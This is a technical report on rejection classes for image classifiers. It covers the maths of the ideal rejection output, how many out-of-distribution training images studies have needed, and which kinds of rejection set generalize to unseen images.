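# Training data for a rejection class in image classifiers: how much is needed, where to get it, and whether it can keep up with attacks

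## What is a rejection class, and what does it learn?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, called its known classes. Most are now neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs of apple leaves, each tagged with the name of a disease. Users will also give the classifier pictures that belong to none of its known classes. For example, if a grower photographs a flower or the side of a tractor, the classifier returns the name of a leaf disease.

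A rejection class is an extra category in a classifier for images that belong to none of the known classes. The developer trains the network on examples of such images as if they were one more kind of object. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work by Matan and co-authors in 1990. Papers also call the extra category a reject, background, garbage, null or outlier class. In this report, an unfamiliar image is one that belongs to none of the known classes ("out-of-distribution", or OOD, in most of the literature), and the rejection set is the unfamiliar images used in training.

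A dataset can cover five leaf diseases fairly thoroughly, but the extra category includes everything that is not an apple leaf, which no dataset can cover. A rejection class is therefore only as useful as its performance on images unlike those in its rejection set.

### Why an ordinary classifier always picks a known class

For K known classes, the last layer of the network produces K numbers called logits, one per class. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

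y_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_c is the logit for class c and y_c the resulting probability. The K outputs add up to 1, so they cannot all be below 1/K. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 9 and 5 give the first class a probability of 0.98, and so do logits of −5 and −9, although neither class has much support in the second case. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), a comparison of detection methods on apple-leaf photographs, attributes classifiers' high confidence on unrelated images to softmax having to divide all the probability among the known classes.

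In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and recorded an average top probability of 91%. They also found that the top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on correctly classified known ones. That suggests the simplest alternative to a rejection class, a confidence threshold, which refuses any image whose top probability falls below a chosen value.

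### The extra output and its loss

A rejection class adds one more logit, z_{K+1}, and softmax now runs over K+1 outputs. Each training image carries a label from 1 to K+1, with K+1 for everything in the rejection set. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which in its weighted form is

L = −(1/N) Σ_n w_c(n) · log y_n,c(n)

where N is the number of training images, c(n) the label of image n, y_n,c(n) the probability that the network gives to that label, and w_c(n) a weight for the class. With weights of 1, a flower from the rejection set adds 3.0 to the sum if the rejection output is 0.05, and only 0.05 if that output is 0.95. Since the outputs still add up to 1, raising the rejection output on the flower lowers the leaf diseases together. The reverse does not hold, as Bisgin and colleagues point out: a low rejection output does not mean that any single known class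 has a high one.

The other common way to use unfamiliar images leaves the network with K outputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced outlier exposure, which trains the network to assign each known class an equal probability of 1/K when it is shown an unfamiliar image. The classifier then rejects images when its confidence is below a threshold.

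### A world of three pixels

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, built an example small enough to draw. Each image is a row of three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so every possible image is a point in a cube. The two known classes are a down ramp, where two adjacent pixels have brightness 2/3 and then 1/3, and an up ramp, where they have brightness 1/3 and then 2/3. Either ramp can sit in the left or right pair of pixels, and Roos added noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel to produce training images. If the unused pixel is black, all possible ramp images lie in four small boxes that together take up about 0.2% of the cube.

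Roos first trained a small network only on ramps. It reached near-perfect accuracy within three passes of 1,000 images. Roos then ran a grid of points from the whole cube through the network and found that the two classes divided the entire cube between them. An image with brightnesses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 slopes neither way, but the network still classified it as one of the ramps. The border between the classes also ran close to real ramp images in many places, so a modest change in brightness could move an image into the other class.

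In a second run, Roos replaced half of the ramp images with random noise, labelled as a third, null class. The two ramp regions shrank until they fitted closely around the real ramps, and the null class filled the rest of the cube. Training took longer than in the first run. The network learned the ramps early but was still improving after 30 passes, which Roos attributes to the slow tightening of the two regions.

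The network had three outputs in both runs, but in the first run the rejection output had no training examples, and the ramps covered everything. Roos saw the same with digits, where a network with an untrained eleventh output never chose it. The rejection set determines the shape of the regions, which a short calculation gives.

### What the ideal rejection output is

Let p(x) be the density of known images at the point x, meaning roughly how often known training images fall near x. Let q(x) be the same for the rejection set, and r the rejection set's share of training. To draw a training image, pick the rejection set with probability r and the known images with probability 1−r, then draw from whichever came up. Images near x arise from the rejection set at a rate of r·q(x), and from the known images at a rate of (1−r)·p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image found at x came from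 the rejection set is the first rate divided by the total:

P(reject|x) = r·q(x) / (r·q(x) + (1−r)·p(x))

The loss pushes the network's rejection output towards this number. Suppose a share s of the training images near x carry the rejection label, and the network's rejection output there is y. The average loss from the choice between rejecting and accepting is −s·log y − (1−s)·log(1−y), which is smallest when y = s. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) extends this argument to all K+1 outputs. The ideal classifier gives the rejection class the probability above and divides the rest among the known classes in their usual proportions.

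| Share of rejection set in training (r) | p is ten times q | p equals q | q is ten times p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Suppose an image lies where known images are ten times as dense as rejection images. At r = 0.5, the ideal output for the rejection class is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or 0.09, and the classifier accepts the image. Changing only the make-up of the training data, to r = 0.9, raises that output to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 0.47. The decision then depends on how the known classes share the other 0.53. If one class gets nearly all of it, the classifier chooses that class. If two classes split it evenly, each gets about 0.27 and the classifier rejects the image.

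Changing r moves the point at which the ideal classifier rejects an image. It does not change the order in which the classifier ranks images, because the output always rises with the ratio q/p. Class weights have the same effect as changing r. Bisgin and colleagues weight each class in inverse proportion to its number of images, so all K+1 classes count equally and the effective r is 1/(K+1), however large the rejection set is.

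The formula also accounts for Roos's cube. Uniform noise has a density of 1 throughout the cube. Inside the four boxes, the ramp images are several hundred times denser, so with r = 0.5 the ideal rejection output is below 1%. Outside the boxes, p is zero, so the ideal output is 100%.

### Where the training images settle nothing

The formula gives zero divided by zero at any point where neither known images nor the rejection set ever fall, and the loss there is the same whatever the network outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend a rejection set whose density is above zero across the whole space of possible images, so that the ideal output is at least defined everywhere.

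Noise does that in theory, and in three dimensions it also does so in practice. If the passes in Roos's second run were as long as in the first, about 15,000 noise images went into the cube, which is plenty to fill it. But a small greyscale digit image has 784 pixels with 256 levels each, so there are more than 10^1888 possible images, and no sample of noise will come close to most of them. A second problem is that with uniform noise as the rejection set, q is constant, so the ideal output ranks images by p alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that a network that has learned to tell some classes of photograph from noise has learned much about photographs of other things.

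A real rejection set therefore leaves most of image space uncovered. In the uncovered regions, the network extrapolates, and its output depends on what it learned from fitting data elsewhere. Even in the covered regions, the formula describes a limit that the network may approach very slowly as its training data grows.

A network trained with a rejection class can sometimes reject inputs far from its training data. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, with a rejection set lying close around them. They then tested it on points from a square 100 units wide, most of them far from any training data, and the network correctly rejected the distant points. They say they cannot guarantee this result in theory. The test was also easier than one on images, because a rejection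 set can surround a cluster in a plane much more easily than a class of photographs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure with ordinary photographs improved a classifier's detection of most other unfamiliar photographs but did not improve its detection of handwritten digits, which look nothing like those photographs. The experiment had no rejection class, but a rejection class learns from the same two sets of images, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

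### Three kinds of image to catch

Most unfamiliar images are ordinary photographs of other things, and some are much easier to reject than others. Near images resemble the known classes more than far images do. For the apple-leaf classifier, Shah uses flowers as the near set and cars as a far one. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard set of tests, defines near images as those that differ from the known ones only in meaning, while far images also differ visibly in style. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses only content to separate near from far for small datasets. For classifiers with a thousand very diverse classes, where resemblance is hard to judge, it sorts the test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them, so "near" in those results means little more than "hard". A poor photograph of a known object, such as a blurred dog, does not count as unfamiliar.

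Fooling images are pictures that people cannot recognise but that a classifier confidently assigns to a known class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved them by repeatedly mutating pictures at random and keeping those that raised the classifier's confidence in some class. Fewer than 50 generations produced static that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Few people would object to rejecting such an image, since it shows nothing. But these images are found by search, and a search can go straight to the regions that the rejection set doesn't cover, where the network has to extrapolate.

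An adversarial example is a genuine image of a known class that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the attacker works out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it increases the classifier's error, then shifts each pixel by the same small amount in that direction. One digit classifier in the paper got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

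An altered 4 is still a 4, so the right answer is arguably "4". Whether a classifier should reject it is a policy choice that depends on how much harm a refusal does. Roos counts a rejected attack image as a successful defence but acknowledges that this suits only some applications. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign, so a human has to step in. They propose penalising a classifier heavily for rejecting images with tiny alterations and lightly, or not at all, for rejecting badly distorted ones. One existing defence they examined rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and scored well by the usual measure. Yet for 99.3% of the test digits, an alteration of no more than 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could trigger a rejection. Anyone able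 to make such alterations could make that classifier unusable without causing a wrong answer.

### Measuring rejection

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher rejection score than a random known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score may be the rejection output or, in a classifier without one, low confidence. Shah's ordinary leaf classifier, judged by its confidence alone, scored 0.415 on flowers, which is worse than guessing. Its confidence was higher for the flower than for the leaf in more than half of the pairs. It scored 0.482 on cars, which were supposed to be the easy case.

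FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. If it accepts 950 of 1,000 known leaf images and 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar flower images, FPR95 is 30%. Some papers reverse the measure. Hendrycks and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, treat unfamiliar images as the positive cases, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones. The two versions can give quite different numbers for the same classifier.

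The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the classifier assigns to a known class when it picks the class with the highest output. It can be high even when AUROC is perfect. Suppose the rejection output is 0.3 for every flower and 0.01 for every leaf. Every flower ranks above every leaf, so AUROC is 1, but if the remaining 0.7 for each flower goes to one disease, the classifier misses every flower. Rejecting any image with a rejection output above 0.1 would fix this without new data. If AUROC were near 0.5, no threshold would help much.

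## How many unfamiliar images does a rejection class need?

Researchers have trained classifiers to reject unfamiliar images using anywhere from ten examples to about a million, and the larger sets have not always worked better. One or two thousand varied photographs look like a reasonable start for a narrow classifier built on a network already trained on a large photo collection. A classifier with a hundred or more diverse classes probably needs tens of thousands, and it may still accept many unfamiliar images. General photographs help little with factory defects or medical scans, no matter how many are used.

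These figures are rough because the experiments behind them used different known classes, test images and training methods, and only a few varied the number of unfamiliar images while holding the rest fixed.

### One known class against everything else

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) varied the number of unfamiliar images from one upwards in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. They studied anomaly detection, in which a program separates one kind of normal image from everything else. This is the simplest case of a rejection class, with only one known class (K = 1), so their numbers do not carry over directly to a classifier that must also tell its known classes apart.

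One of Liznerski and colleagues' benchmarks uses 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, such as aeroplanes, they trained a network to tell it from random photographs, then tested whether the network could tell new photographs of that class from the other 29 classes. They averaged the results over all 30 classes. The random photographs came from the full version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 categories. They removed the thousand categories of the standard version, so the network never trained on the kinds of object it had to reject in the test.

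About 256 random photographs were enough for this plain two-way classifier to beat the best earlier method, which learned from normal images only and had an AUROC of 0.916. With the whole collection, the classifier reached 0.977. A sample of 256 photographs can include at most 256 of the 21,000 remaining categories, or just over 1%, so the network must have generalized to many categories it had not seen. However, the earlier method set a modest standard, since a classifier with an AUROC of 0.916 still ranks about one in twelve pairs of normal and unfamiliar images the wrong way round.

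Liznerski and colleagues compared the classifier with a one-class method that used the same images. The one-class method trains the network to place known images close to a fixed point in its feature space and unfamiliar ones away from it, then rejects images that are too far from that point. The region it accepts is therefore a ball. An ordinary classifier draws a flat boundary through feature space and accepts everything on one side, including places where no training image fell, so it should need more examples.

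The ordinary classifier overtook the one-class method at about 8 unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. On ImageNet and on a set of 200 bird species, the crossover came at about 32. Below those numbers, performance depends heavily on which images the developer picks, and a single badly chosen image can leave the classifier worse than guessing. On handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, however, the ordinary classifier needed many unfamiliar images to compete, while their number hardly affected the one-class method.

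These results are from before 2025, so they no longer show the best performance available. They are still useful because Liznerski and colleagues changed only the size of the rejection set and kept everything else the same. The more recent image studies below each used fixed rejection sets.

### More known classes, more images

A classifier with one known class only has to separate a fairly compact region from everything else. To test a more varied set of known images, Liznerski and colleagues pooled all the classes but one as normal and had the network detect the class they had left out. The network needed more unfamiliar images to do well than with one known class, both on CIFAR-10 and on the 30 ImageNet classes.

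Some of the extra difficulty probably comes from the test images. When trucks are the missing class, cars are among the known ones, so the network has to reject images that look much like those it accepts. The experiment makes the known classes broader and the unfamiliar images more similar to them at the same time.

In the first work on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues drew their unfamiliar images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They often used only around 1% of it, roughly 800,000 images, because they trained briefly, adjusting networks that had already learned the known classes. When they limited the set to 50,000 images, detection got negligibly worse. The code page for the work, *outlier exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich), also offers a cleaned set of 300,000 images as a substitute. Only the 50,000 figure comes from an attempt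 to use fewer images, and the true minimum may be lower.

After training with the same source of unfamiliar images, networks with ten known classes detected unfamiliar images much better than networks with a hundred. Outlier exposure raised AUROC, averaged over test sets that the networks had not trained on, from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and images of the same small size. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, so the hundred-class network also had only a tenth as many examples of each class, which could account for some of the gap.

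Adding images would not necessarily close the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 as the rejection set for the hundred-class network, and the network hardly improved. CIFAR-10 is as large as the 50,000-image web sample that had worked so well, but it covers only ten categories. These numbers also don't transfer exactly to a rejection class. Hendrycks and colleagues tried one and found it less competitive than outlier exposure, so a rejection class might need more images to do equally well.

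More recent figures show a similar decline as the number of known classes grows. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report an AUROC of 0.975 for outlier exposure with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes. The rejection set was Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. With all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as the known classes, the AUROC was only 0.816, even though the unfamiliar images came from the much larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories.

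On the same ImageNet tests, a method that trains on no unfamiliar images scored 0.881 by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes. Shen and colleagues' own method, which used the same rejection set as outlier exposure but learned separate descriptions of the known and unfamiliar features, scored 0.911. A shortage of unfamiliar images is therefore unlikely to have held outlier exposure back, since the rejection set was vast and Shen and colleagues' method got better results from it.

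### Starting from a pretrained network

Developers often start with a pretrained network, which has already learned general visual features from a much larger collection. This can greatly reduce the number of unfamiliar images needed. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a network already pretrained on the 21,000-category ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-100. They then froze it and trained only a new final layer, using the CIFAR-100 images and a few examples of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which served as the unfamiliar classes. The rejection score was the total probability that the layer gave to those ten classes.

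Ten unfamiliar images would barely affect the loss among 50,000 known ones, so Fort and colleagues repeated them until the classes were roughly balanced. With one image from each of ten unfamiliar classes, and the 100 known classes of CIFAR-100, their formula gives (50,000 / 10) × (10 / 100), or 500 repeats. Each unfamiliar image then counts as much as the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class.

| Unfamiliar images in training | AUROC, pretrained only | AUROC, pretrained and then trained on the known classes |
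|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 0.929 | 0.990 |
| 30 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.977 | 0.997 |

With no unfamiliar images, this network's best AUROC was 0.962, which means it ranked 3.8% of pairs wrongly. Ten images cut that share to 1.3%, and a thousand cut it to 0.3%. How the network had been trained beforehand mattered more than the number of unfamiliar images. Even with 1,000 of them, the network that had never trained on the known classes did worse than this one did with ten.

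In these runs, each unfamiliar class had its own output. Fort and colleagues also merged these classes into a single rejection class, and report that the separate labels mattered less once the network had trained on the known classes.

However, the test images came from the same ten classes as the training examples, so a network that had trained on a photograph of a car had to reject other cars. The experiment therefore measures how many examples a network needs to reject a kind of image that the developer already knows about. That is useful when a new kind turns up in service and the developer wants to add it, which is one of the uses Fort and colleagues have in mind. The experiment doesn't measure how well the same network would reject images from outside those classes, such as a tractor or a tax form.

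A handful of examples also works only if the pretrained features already separate the classes well. Fort and colleagues tried a similar procedure on DNA sequences, with 10 known groups of bacteria and 60 unfamiliar ones. Ten examples of each unfamiliar group, 600 in all, brought the AUROC to about 0.86, compared with 0.995 for ten examples per class on the photographs. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the network's features were much weaker on DNA. Its best AUROC without any unfamiliar examples was 0.775, compared with 0.962 on photographs.

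A strong enough pretrained network can work without any unfamiliar images. Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, by comparing each image with two phrases, one naming the normal class and one describing it only as a photo of something. Without further training on normal or unfamiliar images, CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on the 30 ImageNet classes, well above what the earlier networks had reached with their full rejection sets. On handwritten digits, however, it scored only 0.590. Further training with both kinds of images raised that to 0.960.

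Such results count only the images the developer collects, not the pretraining data, which may well include the kinds of object that later serve as unfamiliar ones in the test. Liznerski and colleagues warn that scores on standard benchmarks might therefore not carry over to other images, although they cite a check by CLIP's developers in which removing overlapping images made little difference on average.

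### A rejection class with 1,600 images

The apple-leaf study by Shah is closer to what a developer would build. It has five known classes, 8,527 known training images and a true extra output for everything else. The rejection set made up about one training image in six, with 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. The study started with a small network pretrained on ImageNet.

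Shah tested it on three collections not used in training: 8,041 photographs of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers. The AUROC was 1.000 for cars and textures and 0.999 for flowers, and the FPR95 was at most 0.1% on each. Accuracy on the leaf diseases, averaged over the five classes, was 0.944, slightly better than the ordinary classifier's 0.934.

Only part of the improvement over the ordinary classifier comes from the unfamiliar images. Shah's rejection-class model also replaced softmax with six independent yes-or-no outputs, which could all be low at once. A five-output version of the same design, trained without unfamiliar images, scored 0.751 on cars and 0.794 on flowers, where the softmax classifier had done worse than guessing. The rejection set and the sixth output therefore raised the flowers score from 0.794 to 0.999, which is still a very large gain.

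Taken at face value, 1,600 general photographs solved the problem. There are several reasons to hesitate.

It is a single study by one researcher, who ran small searches over the training settings and reported the best configuration for each method. One of the baseline figures may also be wrong. Shah gives the ordinary classifier's AUROC on flowers as 0.415 in the main results and 0.58 in a later analysis. The two add up to almost 1, which is what would happen if the score were reversed in one of the calculations. This does not affect the results for the rejection class, but it suggests the numbers need an independent check.

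The task is also narrow. Apple leaves photographed in an orchard look much alike, and almost everything else looks different from them. A similar result is plausible for other narrow classifiers, such as one that grades X-rays of a single joint or sorts coins. We can infer little from the apple leaf result about a classifier whose known classes already include hundreds of everyday objects.

The most serious doubt is whether the network learned what an apple leaf is. All the known images came from one dataset of orchard photographs, and all the unfamiliar ones, in training and in testing, came from elsewhere. The two groups may differ in resolution, compression, lighting or framing as well as in content, so a network could get a near-perfect score just by recognising orchard photographs.

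Shah's comparison of methods offers some evidence on this but doesn't settle it. Outlier exposure with the same 1,600 photographs scored 0.873 on cars and 0.826 on flowers. The best of the other methods, which trains the network to produce larger outputs for leaves than for other images, scored 0.938 and 0.952. Both methods could also have used any telltale difference between the image sources, yet neither came near 1.000. But a rejection class learns directly to separate leaf images from the rest, so it would exploit such a difference most fully. It was also trained from the general ImageNet network, while the other two methods adjusted a finished leaf classifier in small steps.

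A better test would use unfamiliar pictures from the same orchards and cameras, such as bark, fruit, hands or the leaves of other trees. Shah kept only the five largest single-disease classes from the original dataset and dropped several rarer ones, whose leaves would have made a hard set of unfamiliar images from the same source.

Shah calls the result an upper bound of sorts because developers rarely have labelled examples of what they will meet in use. That seems too cautious in one way, since the 1,600 photographs were not examples of the test images and anyone can gather a general set of that size. If the network did rely on the source of the images, though, the result is still an upper bound, because performance in a real orchard could be much worse. Shah did not try fewer than 1,600 images, which is 80% of the 2,000 in ImageNet-O, so fewer might be enough.

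### When the images come from the same source

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises the standard practice of taking unfamiliar images from a different dataset, because the detector tends to overfit the differences between the datasets. It then cannot reliably reject unfamiliar content from the same source as the known images.

Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results look consistent with this. Two of their test sets, Places365 and LSUN, are collections of scenes. An ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold performed similarly on both, with an FPR95 of 61% on Places365 and 54% on a version of LSUN shrunk to fit the network. After outlier exposure with Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs have also been shrunk, FPR95 was still 45% on Places365 but fell to 0.00% on the shrunken LSUN. It is hard to see how the content of the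 scenes could explain such a gap. Traces of how the files were prepared are a more likely explanation, though Shen and colleagues did not test for it.

A classifier that relies on such traces can also refuse a genuine apple leaf photographed with a different phone. Shah measured accuracy only on leaves from the original dataset, so the study cannot rule this out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives some reason to worry, reporting that outlier exposure cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on known objects under changed conditions. This probably happened because the network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of inputs.

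One way to remove the shortcut is to take the known and unfamiliar training images from a single collection. Shen and colleagues did this with ImageNet, using 100 classes as the known ones and 800 others as the rejection set. They give the set's size in classes rather than images, but a typical ImageNet class has over a thousand photographs, so the set could have held close to a million. The test images came from four other collections, covering wildlife, scenes and textures. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.858, with an FPR95 of 69%. Shen and colleagues' own method lowered FPR95 to 64%, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.808.

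Shen and colleagues' 0.858 is well below the 1.000 that Shah reached with 1,600 images, but the choice of method and the breadth of the known classes, rather than the image source, could explain most of the gap. Shen and colleagues had 100 varied known classes where Shah had five kinds of leaf, and they used outlier exposure, not a rejection class. Shah's own run of outlier exposure scored between 0.826 and 0.933, a range that includes 0.858. Shen and colleagues do show that hundreds of varied outlier classes don't guarantee good rejection, even on test images that come from other collections.

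### Near images and specialised images

A given rejection set works less well against near images than against far ones. In ImageNet tests by Shen and colleagues, their own method, trained once on a single rejection set, had an FPR95 of 31% on far images and 41% on near ones. Of two other recent methods trained on unfamiliar images, one had an FPR95 of 50% on far images and 63% on near ones, and the other had 52% and 68%. A developer who expects mostly near images should therefore plan for a larger rejection set or one with more near images.

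It is not always obvious which images are near, though, because human judgements of resemblance only roughly predict what a network will confuse. For most of the methods in Shah's study, cars were about as hard as flowers, and textures were the easiest.

For some tasks, the number of general photographs barely matters. Liznerski and colleagues tested MVTec-AD, a benchmark of factory photographs in which the normal images show, for example, intact screws and the unfamiliar ones show damaged screws. Adding more ImageNet photographs to the rejection set made almost no difference. With the entire collection, the ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the one-class method about 0.70, while a specialised method built on a pretrained network scored about 0.99. Pictures of cats and trucks look so unlike screws that they don't help the network learn to tell an intact screw from a scratched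 one.

Medical images raise the same problem. *RODEO* (2025) compares sources of unfamiliar images for outlier detection. With a fixed set of ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images, the detector scored 87.3 out of 100 on CIFAR-10, but only 64.6 on the factory photographs, 61.8 on CT scans of the head and 69.3 on MRI scans of the brain.

Such a classifier needs examples of actual defects or other abnormalities, which are scarce. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) make this point about industrial machines, which run without faults most of the time and so produce few faulty recordings. They argue that a detector should work without unfamiliar examples and improve as more become available, as their own method does for text. For images, the one-class method that Liznerski and colleagues tested also works without unfamiliar examples, and it held up better when they were few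 or uninformative.

The table below gives the main results by setting. The results come from different tests and methods, so a higher AUROC in one row does not mean its rejection set is better.

| Study | Known classes | Rejection set | Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liznerski and colleagues, 2022 | 1 ImageNet class | About 256 random photographs | 29 other ImageNet classes | Above 0.916 |
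| Liznerski and colleagues, 2022 | 1 ImageNet class | All of the large ImageNet, minus the standard 1,000 classes | 29 other ImageNet classes | 0.977 |
| Liznerski and colleagues, 2022 | Intact examples of 1 factory product | All of the large ImageNet | Defective examples | 0.66 |
| Shah, 2026 | 5 kinds of apple leaf | 1,600 photographs | Cars, textures, flowers | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2018 | 10 (CIFAR-10) | Roughly 800,000 web images; 50,000 did nearly as well | Several collections not used in training | 0.978 |
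| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2018 | 100 (CIFAR-100) | Same source | Several collections not used in training | 0.879 |
| Fort and colleagues, 2021 | 100 (CIFAR-100) | 10 photographs, one per unfamiliar class | The same 10 unfamiliar classes | 0.987 |
| Fort and colleagues, 2021 | 100 (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 photographs, 100 per unfamiliar class | The same 10 unfamiliar classes | 0.997 |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | 100 ImageNet classes | 800 other ImageNet classes | Wildlife, scenes, textures | 0.858 |
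| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Images from the 21,000-category ImageNet | Wildlife, scenes, textures | 0.816 |

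## Which images teach a classifier to reject kinds it has never seen?

The best rejection sets contain images that are similar to each known class but differ from it in many ways. A large set that covers only a narrow range of images can still leave the classifier accepting most images of kinds it has never seen. Developers with a large pool of photographs can do better than selecting at random by choosing images that the classifier still mistakes for known classes, as long as those images are of many different kinds.

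Some rejection sets can work much better than others. Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a rejection class, using a different dataset as the rejection set each time. The network rejected only 21% of unfamiliar images when trained with SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, but 85% when trained with CIFAR-100, minus the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Both collections contain tens of thousands of images.

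In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) sorted the cleaned set of 300,000 web images into six groups of similar pictures. Using CIFAR-100 for the known classes, they trained one network to reject images from a single group and another to reject the same number of images spread evenly over all six. The second network had a much lower FPR95.

### Closing off the space around the known classes

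Just before its output layer, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, which are the image's coordinates in a feature space. *RODEO* analyses a simple case. Suppose the known images sit close to the origin of this space, and the rejection set sits close to a single point 10 units to the right. The best boundary is flat and runs halfway between them. The classifier then rejects everything to the right of the boundary but accepts everything to the left, including unfamiliar images a thousand units away. If the rejection set instead spreads evenly over a sphere of radius 10 around the origin, the best boundary is a sphere of radius 5, and the classifier rejects everything outside it.

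In this picture, each tight cluster of rejection images supplies one flat wall. Closing off a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 walls, which is three in a plane and 513 in a feature space of 512 dimensions, a common size. A network can work with fewer because training also changes the features, so the network can learn to map many kinds of unfamiliar image to the same part of the space.

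The sphere describes an ideal classifier, but Vernekar and colleagues considered how a real network behaves beyond its rejection set. The common type of network they studied divides the input space into regions, and each logit is a linear function of the input within a region. A straight line away from the known images eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the logit that rises fastest along the line increases its lead over the others, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

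For example, suppose that at distance t along such a line, the nearest known class has a logit of 8 − t and the rejection class has a logit of 2t − 4. The logits are equal at t = 4. At t = 5 the rejection class leads by 3, which gives it a probability of 0.95 if only those two classes are compared, and at t = 10 it leads by 18. Training on rejection images just beyond t = 4 could teach the network to switch to the rejection class there, and it would then reject everything further out without having trained on any of it.

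However, the slopes may change again at, say, t = 20, where there are no training images, and a known class could again have the highest score. This is why Vernekar and colleagues cannot guarantee the result, even for a rejection set that completely surrounds the known classes. Their reasoning about infinitely long lines also doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness.

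They still recommend a rejection class over outlier exposure when the unfamiliar images closely surround the known ones. Outlier exposure needs the known classes to have equal probabilities far from the data, so their logits would have to rise equally fast in every outermost region, and training doesn't enforce that. In their experiment with points in a plane, a network trained to give equal probabilities on the surrounding outliers was highly confident about many of the distant points that a network with a rejection class had rejected. Both methods worked when they scattered the training outliers over the whole test square.

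### Scoring a set before training

Comparing candidate rejection sets directly means training a classifier on each and testing it on all the others, which takes one full training run per candidate. Abbasi and colleagues propose three measures that take less computation and need only an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes. They call a rejection set protective if it closely covers all the known classes in that classifier's feature space.

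Softmax-based entropy measures how evenly the candidate images spread over the known classes. The developer runs every candidate through the ordinary classifier, which has to assign each to some known class, and records the share p_k that lands in class k. The entropy is

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

where a class that receives no images adds zero. It is highest, at log K, when every class receives the same share. Suppose a four-class network receives 1,000 candidates and assigns 250 to each class. The entropy is then ln 4, or 1.39. If it assigns 970 to one class and 10 to each of the others, the entropy is only 0.17. The second set leaves three of the classes almost unguarded.

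Entropy cannot show whether the 250 images in a class surround it or all sit on the same side. The coverage ratio does this by looking at neighbours. For each candidate, the developer finds the k nearest known images in feature space (Abbasi and colleagues use k = 4). The ratio is

R = (known images that are a near neighbour of at least one candidate) / N

where N is the number of known images. If the four-class network has 4,000 known images and every candidate has a different four as its neighbours, R is 1. If the 250 candidates in each class are all in one spot and share the same four neighbours, they reach only 16 known images, so R is 0.004, although the entropy is still 1.39.

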